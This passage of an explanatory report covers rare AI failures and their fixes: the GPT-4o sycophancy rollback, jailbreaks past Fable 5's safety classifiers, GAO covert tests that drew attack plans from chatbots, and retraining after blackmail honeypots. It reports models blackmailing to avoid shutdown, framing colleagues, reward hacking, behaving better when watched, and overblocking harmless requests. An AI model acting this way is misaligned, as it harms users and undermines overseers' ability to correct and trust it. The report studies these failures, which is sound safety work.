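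Although importance sampling performed better, Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that use a model's internal activity, because some failures may be practically impossible to find by searching. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from the input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but estimating how often that code will appear is easy, because the codes behave like random numbers. A language model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret password might pose a similar problem. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their setting is unrealistic, and random strings and single tokens are very different from an agent that spends an hour deleting someone's files.

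### Estimating the risk in a model's answers

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the prompts. For a given prompt, they estimate how likely the model is to answer harmfully. To get more harmful answers, they sample from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it.

To make the unsafe version, the researchers compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to that activity as the model writes. If they add too much, the unsafe version gives answers that the original would almost never give, which makes the estimate erratic. To limit this, they can blend the two versions, or let the unsafe one start an answer and the original finish it. They choose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the prompts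 and use the same settings for every prompt.

On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked on 40 harmless but leading questions that might cause the model to flatter the user or make things up.

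This check can't verify the lowest probabilities. If 10,000 ordinary samples contain no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000. The comparison also left out prompts for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer. For one request, the method estimates a probability of about 5 in a trillion, which may be right, but ordinary sampling hasn't confirmed any estimate nearly that low. The method also needs a judge that recognises harm and access to the model's internal numbers, which outside testers of commercial models rarely get. Angell and colleagues didn't test reasoning models or conversations with several turns.

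In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a related method. They blend a model with a less safety-trained version of it, measure the failure rate in blends that fail often, and extrapolate to the original model. They report needing 30 times fewer samples, but warn that the trend they extrapolate is only an observed pattern and may not hold in other settings.

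A low estimated failure rate for one prompt is very little help in predicting the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it a better attack. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the rewordings.

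The researchers therefore combine estimates from many prompts. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test prompts with a risk no higher than $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

Forecasts based on 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests were close to the results for the other 70%. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same question were probably in both groups. Forecasting results for questions on a subject missing from the test would be harder.

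### When the trials don't resemble real use

The rule of three treats each conversation as a separate draw, but failures often come in clusters. Suppose a million test conversations come from 10,000 users, each of whom asks for much the same thing 100 times. If all of a user's conversations pass or fail together, the test contains only 10,000 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 3 per million to 3 per 10,000. With weaker dependence, a rough correction is

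$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of conversations per user and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Even a correlation of 0.1 would cut the million conversations to about 92,000. Sampling 10,000 answers to one prompt has the same weakness, since it gives a good estimate for that prompt and almost nothing about others.

These bounds are less reliable when users are adversarial, because such users don't choose prompts at random. If a request has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Attackers can also learn from each refusal and share what works. A phrasing that appeared once in 10 million test conversations might appear once in 10,000 after someone posts it online, and it would then cause a thousand times as many failures even if the model hadn't changed. Jones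 and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt, and they left the study of changes in the kinds of prompts people send for later work.

The way people use a system also changes for innocent reasons. Williams and colleagues mention world events, the time of year, and changes in privacy rules that alter which conversations a developer can replay. If 1% of real conversations are of a kind the test didn't include, finding no failures in the test puts no limit on the failure rate among them. The overall failure rate could in principle be as high as 1%, even if the developer tested millions of conversations.

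Wu and Hilton suggest testing on an artificial range of inputs wide enough to give every possible real input at least some small probability. This might even catch a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is in training. If no input is more than $K$ times as likely in real use as in the test, then

$$p_{\text{use}} \leq K\,p_{\text{test}}.$$

A test this wide would give each input a very small probability, so $K$ could be huge. If $K$ is a million, a developer who wants to keep the failure rate in use below one in 1,000 has to show that the failure rate in the test is below one in a billion.

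## Returning to an earlier version and blocking requests

When users run into a fault that testing missed, the developer often has to act before anyone fully understands the cause. It can restore the previous version or block the requests that lead to the fault, and both fixes are quick because they don't involve retraining the model. OpenAI restored an earlier version of ChatGPT in April 2025, after an update made it flatter people. In June 2026, Anthropic blocked requests after researchers got past the safeguards on its newest model.

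### How an update made GPT-4o flatter people

A sycophantic model puts pleasing the user ahead of being honest or useful. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's earlier and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

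OpenAI tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them in one update. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

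Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the training scores each answer as

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{user}},$$

where $w$ is the weight given to what users like. A frank answer gets 0.9 from the main signal and 0.4 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher as long as $w$ is below 0.375. If three changes each add 0.15 to $w$, any one of them leaves the frank answer ahead. All three together bring $w$ to 0.45, and the training now rewards flattery. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights.

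### What OpenAI tested before the update

OpenAI ran offline tests on the combined model, using fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had a written policy discouraging it and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

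One weakness of the A/B test was that it counted thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for getting. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the test. The heart drugs in CAST similarly improved the surrogate measure in patients who were then more likely to die. OpenAI also admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback. People may enjoy being agreed with today but be worse off after a month, which a short trial won't detect.

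OpenAI's staff also spend time talking to each new model before release, in what they call "vibe checks". Some of these expert testers said the new version felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against the good test results. It launched the model because users in the trial liked it, and a week later described the decision as "the wrong call".

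OpenAI has since promised to give such impressions more weight. That seems sensible, but one case is weak evidence for trusting experts over measurements. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If this is common, letting testers veto a launch would block many good updates. It's much clearer that a company with a policy against sycophancy should have had a test for it.

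### Putting the old version back

OpenAI monitored the new version for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions (the system prompt), which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

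The rollback worked because the earlier version had much less of the fault and OpenAI could still run it. In other cases, the developer may have deleted the old version, or changed so much of the surrounding software that the old model no longer works with it. The old version may also have the same fault in a milder form. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, so the rollback probably reduced the problem to its earlier level without removing it.

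A rollback doesn't stop the next update from causing the same fault. OpenAI therefore said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also planned to change how it collects feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI published these plans within days of the rollback, so they aren't evidence that sycophancy stayed down. Neither account gives a rate of sycophancy before, during or after the update, so there is no baseline for later measurements.

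Emotional over-reliance, a fault related to flattery, was one of the dangers OpenAI associated with the April update. In the replay study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 encouraged it more than twice as often as GPT-5.2 had. This shows that a fault of this general kind can become more common again after a company has promised to watch for it. It doesn't show that flattery came back, and these are different models from GPT-4o.

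Returning to an earlier version helps little against a weakness that every version shares. Most models will give harmful help if someone finds the right way to ask, and the earlier version may be even easier to trick. Its main advantage may be that it is less capable, so tricking it does less damage. Anthropic used this idea in Claude Fable 5, where blocked requests go to a less capable model.

### How a safety classifier and its margin work

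Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend important computer systems. Fable 5 came with safety classifiers that were supposed to keep everyone else from using the model's dangerous abilities.

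Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a cybersecurity classifier with two stages. A probe, a small detector that works on the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. Anything suspicious goes to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. This saves money because the expensive check runs only on the small share of traffic that the probe flags. But the second model doesn't check harmful requests that the probe misses.

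Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges, then on modified versions that resembled the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and finally on attacks from its own automated attackers. On most Anthropic products, a flagged request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In one test of hacking ability, where nobody tried to evade the safeguards, the classifier flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns, so the model may do a fair amount of work before it is blocked.

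The company has to decide how suspicious a request must be before the classifier blocks it. Suppose that a million requests include 100 harmful ones. At one setting, the classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. At a stricter setting, it catches 99 but wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50,000. The stricter setting therefore stops four more harmful requests but blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those four requests could do, which might range from producing spam to shutting down a hospital.

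Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much wider than in any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a minor jailbreak may get past the classifier but reach only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to do harm.

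This works only if most jailbreaks are minor. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which obtain one kind of dangerous help, and universal ones, which unblock a whole range of it. A wider margin would not help against a universal jailbreak.

### What the tests of Fable 5 had found

Press reports of the launch often mentioned more than 1,000 hours of attacks that failed to produce a universal jailbreak. The claim is accurate, but most of those hours come from a public competition in which people attacked a different model, Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. The competition had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours. That is an average of 36 seconds per attempt, so many were probably quick tries rather than patient work by experts.

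The system card also describes several other tests.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on a single task |
| Private competition | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
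| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | About five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak, and five more seeking a universal one | Exploited one flaw in the Firefox browser; no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of short tasks |

The automated attacker completed 57% of the same tasks on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards, so the new safeguards were clearly stronger. Anthropic also acknowledges weaknesses in the competitions. Participants couldn't use highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, and identity checks and the short duration limited the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself.

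In the most worrying result, experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. By release, they had not reliably completed a long attack, but they were still working on it. The institute warned that these results were interim and that the time taken shouldn't be used to compare Fable 5 with other models. Even so, the experts found a weakness that 2,000 submissions to the private competition had missed.

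Together, the tests predicted fairly well what kind of failure would come next. They suggested that a skilled team would soon find a way to get limited help with software flaws, but that a universal jailbreak would be much harder. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and thought perfect safeguards were probably impossible. The tests could not predict how the government would react.

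### The bypass and the suspension

Within three days of the launch, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic disputed a separate jailbreak claim made around the same time, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

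On 12 June the government applied export controls to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, so Anthropic had to block foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. Because it could not reliably check a user's nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

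Anthropic describes what prompted the order but not the government's reasoning, though it is easy to see reasons for concern. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5, and only the safeguards keep the public from using them. If one team could bypass the safeguards within days, others might too, and they might not report it. Officials who saw code for a working exploit had no agreed standard for judging how serious it was. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had been released without the same safeguards, so the government may have been worried about the underlying abilities as well as this bypass.

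Anthropic says the bypass revealed nothing dangerous. In its own tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had reached only the safety margin, where Fable 5 blocks routine defensive work as a precaution.

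This is a good argument that the answers in the report did little harm, because a criminal who could get the same answers from a weaker model would gain very little by getting them from Fable 5. It is a weaker argument about what the technique could do, because the technique still got past the safeguards. Showing that the technique was harmless would require trying it on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do and finding that it failed. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such abilities, but its post gives no results from such a test.

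Both sides could therefore be right about different questions. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much more the user can do than with existing tools, how many kinds of task the technique works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass would score low on the first two. A shared scale might have shortened the dispute, but a company that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores.

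### Blocking a technique and blocking its class

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

If 1% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, someone who made 69 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic can look for patterns of misuse and act against them. The figure is still good evidence that the reported failure has mostly stopped.

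The classifier's success rate on the reported jailbreak doesn't show how well it would block similar ones. There may be many other ways of asking for the same forbidden help. A classifier trained on one jailbreak may have learned to recognise that help, in which case it should catch most of the others, or it may have learned features of that particular method. A test on close variants held out of training would distinguish these possibilities, but Anthropic doesn't report such a test in its post.

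The class is also hard to define, because Anthropic doesn't want to block all of it. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are and aren't meant to prevent. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company doesn't aim to block all vulnerability discovery, and considers it lower-risk to find vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. So a researcher who gets Fable 5 to find a vulnerability may have bypassed the classifiers, or may have made a request that Anthropic is willing to allow.

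In September 2026 Anthropic again changed what it allows. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people may use that version to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so if someone repeated that part of their work on Fable 5.1, it might succeed without counting as a failure. The change could be a good decision, since defenders need to find flaws before they can repair them. But it means that nobody can judge whether the June fix has lasted just by checking whether the newer model still refuses.

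No independent measurement of the new classifier seems to have appeared by December 2026. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but it gives no figures, and the old safeguards had just failed. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute that had made progress against the original safeguards didn't test Anthropic's latest model before its September release.

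After a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), rollbacks and classifiers no longer help, because anyone with a copy can keep running the old version without a filter.

### The cost in harmless requests

Fable 5 blocked harmless requests from the start. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports a complaint from the head of a security research team at IBM that the model rejected anything even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Another researcher found that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards.

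Anthropic had expected complaints, but one of its standard tests would not have predicted them. On a set of sensitive but harmless requests, Anthropic found that Fable 5 refused 0.01% when used without a system prompt and 0.49% in the consumer app. The set covered 16 areas of the company's usage policy, so it probably contained few of the ordinary programming requests that users complained about. The test also counted refusals, so it would normally miss requests that were sent to Opus 4.8 and answered there. It may have accurately measured how often people got no help but been a poor guide to how often they got the model they had asked for.

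Anthropic says the new classifier in the June fix flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Readers can tell roughly how much of the reported technique the classifier stops, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless requests it flags.

For biology, the problem was blocking too many harmless requests. At launch, Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5 because the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier. The company had rewritten the rules for what to block, asked internal and external experts to comment, made new training examples from the rules, and retrained the classifier on them. In Anthropic's own testing, this cut the number of biology requests that went to a less capable model by about 85%. Most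 of the benefit should go to people with everyday questions about symptoms, test results or schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked.

A developer can get a reduction like this by making the classifier less strict, which lets through more harmful requests along with the harmless ones, or by making it better at telling them apart, which may not let through any more harmful requests. Anthropic says it did the second, and rewriting the rules in detail is a sensible way to do this. But it reports only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Without the rate of missed harmful requests before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from distinguishing requests more accurately and how much from being less strict.

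The same caution applies to the cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says wrongly block 60% fewer harmless requests. The company attributes part of this improvement to its decision to allow the discovery of vulnerabilities. That decision may be right if the old rule was too strict, but the part of the drop it caused doesn't show that the safeguards have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

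### Covert tests of four chatbots

The strongest outside evidence about blocking in ordinary products comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public matters for the US Congress. In spring 2026, its staff posed as users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning an attack. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the companies didn't know about the tests. The GAO published its findings on 18 November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*.

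The investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to help plan a mass-casualty bombing and two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards, including refusals and account suspensions, triggered on all four. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators still got past them and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing. After consulting experts and checking what they safely could, they judged the plans "largely viable".

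Four tests are too few to compare the companies, and the GAO agreed with Anthropic that they weren't statistically significant. But they still provide evidence about chatbot safeguards in general. If the investigators had the same, independent chance of success on each chatbot, they would succeed four times out of four less than 5% of the time unless that chance was above about 47%. Independence is doubtful, since the investigators presumably got better with practice. Still, the result would be very surprising if the safeguards usually withstood a day of determined effort.

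It's less clear how much the chatbots helped. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to make the plans. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that some answers contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, and that one proposed date didn't match the event it was meant to coincide with. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Hong and colleagues made such a comparison in their laboratory trial and found that AI helped much less than forecasters had expected.

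The GAO's results don't show whether Fable 5's classifiers work, because the tests came before its release. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the tested versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Fable 5's new classifiers also cover only certain subjects, such as hacking and biology, so they might not catch a plan to attack a substation with conventional weapons. In that case the model's own training and the company's monitoring would have to prevent the harm. Monitoring was slow in at least one of the GAO's tests, where the company suspended the investigator's account only after testing had ended.

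All four companies told the GAO that they were strengthening their safeguards or had already done so. OpenAI also replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK reports that the newer model generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives, though nobody outside OpenAI verified this. The comparison is useful, but replaying old requests can't show how an attacker would adapt to the newer model's answers.

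## Retraining a model against a discovered failure

Retraining changes the model itself, unlike adding a safety classifier. Developers usually train the model on situations like the one in which it failed, each paired with a better response.

In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, the training adjusts the model's internal numbers $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

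where $x_i$ is a situation and $y_i$ is the desired response. The sum covers only the situations in the training set, so two models can do equally well on it and behave quite differently elsewhere. Suppose every example shows an AI declining to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. A model that has learned not to threaten engineers fits these examples, and so does a model that has learned not to coerce anyone. The developer wants the broader lesson, but the training score doesn't show which one the model has learned.

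### The blackmail honeypot

The best-documented case began with a test that Anthropic published in 2025. In one version, a model works as a company's email agent, with the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is about to wipe it and that the man in charge of the wipe is having an affair. It can accept the decision or threaten to expose him. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Models from other companies also resorted to blackmail in these tests.

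The designers gave the model a strong motive and an obvious means, so the 96% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The study's abstract, on the website of the research training programme MATS, reports no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. It also reports that Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test, which makes the blackmail harder to dismiss as play-acting.

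In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's training might have rewarded this sort of behaviour by accident or its safety training might have left a gap. They think it was mostly a gap. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chat without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, which included a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name, as though some of the safety training was tied to the name Claude.

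### Training on near copies of the test

Anthropic first tried retraining the model on examples of its own good behavior. It generated tens of thousands of scenarios that, like its honeypots, gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. An automated judge then kept the transcripts in which the model hadn't acted unethically. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these transcripts and measured its average rate of misconduct across three honeypots, which tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

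The rate fell only from 22% to 15%, although every example showed the right behaviour in almost the right situation. One reason may be that the model had written the responses itself. It already avoided the bait most of the time, so it had little to learn from the examples.

Next, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to respect established rules and be open about its uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training. The new responses tended to discuss why the harmful option was wrong, whereas the old ones had often ignored it. Training on the new responses cut the rate to about 3%, and training on a set nearly three times as large cut it to about 1%.

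The researchers then tried training data that looked much less like the test. In the "difficult advice" set, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one example, a power grid's security architect asks whether to relax a rule requiring human approval before automated defences can cut capacity. Claude drafted an answer to each question, then a fresh copy of Claude rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave.

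| Training set added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misconduct in the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, bait avoided | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| Larger version of the same set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice set worked as well as training on the largest honeypot set, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. When the researchers left out the final rewriting step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. So the subject of the conversations had little effect by itself, and most of the improvement depended on the quality of the answers.

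Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct behaviour. That is plausible, but the rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of the ethical explanations.

### Why Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate did not carry over

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from the honeypots, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

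The blackmail probably resulted from a wider gap in the model's safety training, and training on honeypots corrected the model's behaviour only in similar situations. The released models differ in too many ways to show this. Better evidence comes from the experimental versions of Claude Sonnet 4, which started out the same. Training on honeypots reduced misconduct in honeypots but didn't improve results on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of simulated situations. The version trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older form of that assessment.

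Training on near copies of a test also makes the test less useful. A low blackmail rate was some evidence that a model wouldn't do other harmful things to achieve a goal, but after the training it mostly showed that the training had worked on blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They still consider it sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to a particular jailbreak.

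This matters for Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 earned its score on a kind of scenario it had trained on. The later models had no such training, but their training data may have included accounts of the scenario, which Anthropic had published and which was widely discussed. Kutasov and colleagues avoided that problem by using models whose original training had ended before the scenario was published.

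### Documents, stories and unused tools

If the misbehavior came partly from fiction about dangerous AI, training on different fiction might help. Anthropic generated stories about AIs that behave well and documents that discuss its constitution, and trained a model on them before giving it a small amount of ordinary chat training. With a large set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than the 22% in the earlier experiments because this model had much less safety training and the figure covers only blackmail.

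None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations, so the improvement is unlikely to be a memorised response to the test. But a 19% blackmail rate is still high, and the researchers don't know which features of the stories helped. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Opus 4.5 still had this gap, which suggests that a model can learn facts about a character without fully adopting it.

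In a smaller experiment, Anthropic changed the reinforcement learning that followed by adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chats in which users made harmful requests. The tools weren't useful for the task, but the model's honeypot scores improved somewhat faster than with the original chats.

Developers also need to know whether such gains survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues gave four versions of a smaller model further reinforcement learning, and the versions that started out better aligned remained so. This was a fairly easy test, since the further training also aimed to make the models less harmful. Most of a commercial model's reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks, and can accidentally reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would keep a model from learning to cheat this way.

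### Faults that come back with a cue

In November 2025, Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more widely. They found that chat-style safety training then corrected its behaviour in chat-like tests but not in agent tasks, so a developer who relied on the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied the same kind of problem outside Anthropic. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. Such training is known to make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. After they trained the model further on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, it gave almost no harmful answers to standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But when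 the prompt asked for an answer formatted like the insecure code, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that cue.

That rate is still low, and the retraining had removed most of the fault even with the cue present. Mixing the harmless chat and the insecure code in a single training set hid the fault much more effectively. When 90% of the set was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, compared with 25% when the prompt contained the coding cue. A model can therefore pass the standard test and still often give misaligned answers when the cue is present.

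Inoculation prompting was the alternative that worked best in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study. During training in which the model might learn to cheat, the developer tells it in the prompt that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the training no longer connects cheating with being the kind of AI that breaks rules.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated this experiment at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation. They gave the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that the rewards favoured cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in other scenarios, for example by framing a colleague or blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system. Cheating models trained with inoculation prompts had misalignment scores very close to those of models that never learned to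 cheat. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues, which found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

Inoculated models can also still show the unwanted behavior in response to certain prompts. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 learned from a set of biographical answers to identify as Hitler when questions came in a certain format. It did so 31% of the time without inoculation, while seven of the ten models trained with inoculation did so at most 1% of the time under normal conditions. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character, the rate was close to 100%. Even telling the model never to adopt one could trigger the Hitler persona. The results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

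This experiment trained the model on answers it hadn't written, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. To get closer to reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers. When later given the exact inoculation prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar or opposite prompts no longer had any visible effect. The problem may therefore be smaller in Anthropic's training than in the most striking examples, but it probably doesn't disappear.

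*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a possible way to find such cues. The prompts that most strongly revived the suppressed behaviour produced internal activity similar to that produced by the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicted the revival better than wording alone. A developer might use it to choose which prompts to test.

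### When retraining also changes test recognition

A retrained model may do better on a test because it behaves better or because it has become better at recognising the test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran into this problem in a study published in September 2025. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Covert actions became rarer, but the models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as a reason to think that models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation.

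Take again the invented model that misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it recognises a test and in 2% when it doesn't. If retraining raises the share of test cases it recognises from 40% to 90%, the measured rate falls from

$$0.4 \times 0.1\% + 0.6 \times 2\% = 1.24\%$$

to

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 2\% = 0.29\%.$$

The measured rate would fall by more than three quarters, even though the model would behave exactly as before in every case it didn't recognise as a test. Users would see no improvement unless the model also began to mistake real use for a test. The anti-scheming training probably improved both the model's behaviour and its ability to recognise tests, but the fall in the measured rate isn't enough to work out how much each contributed.

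Expecting to be watched can have a similar effect. In *Propensities Please* (2026), models chose the misaligned action at most 1% of the time when the scenario gave no hint about monitoring, but 7–15% of the time when it indicated that nobody was monitoring them.

### Automated researchers

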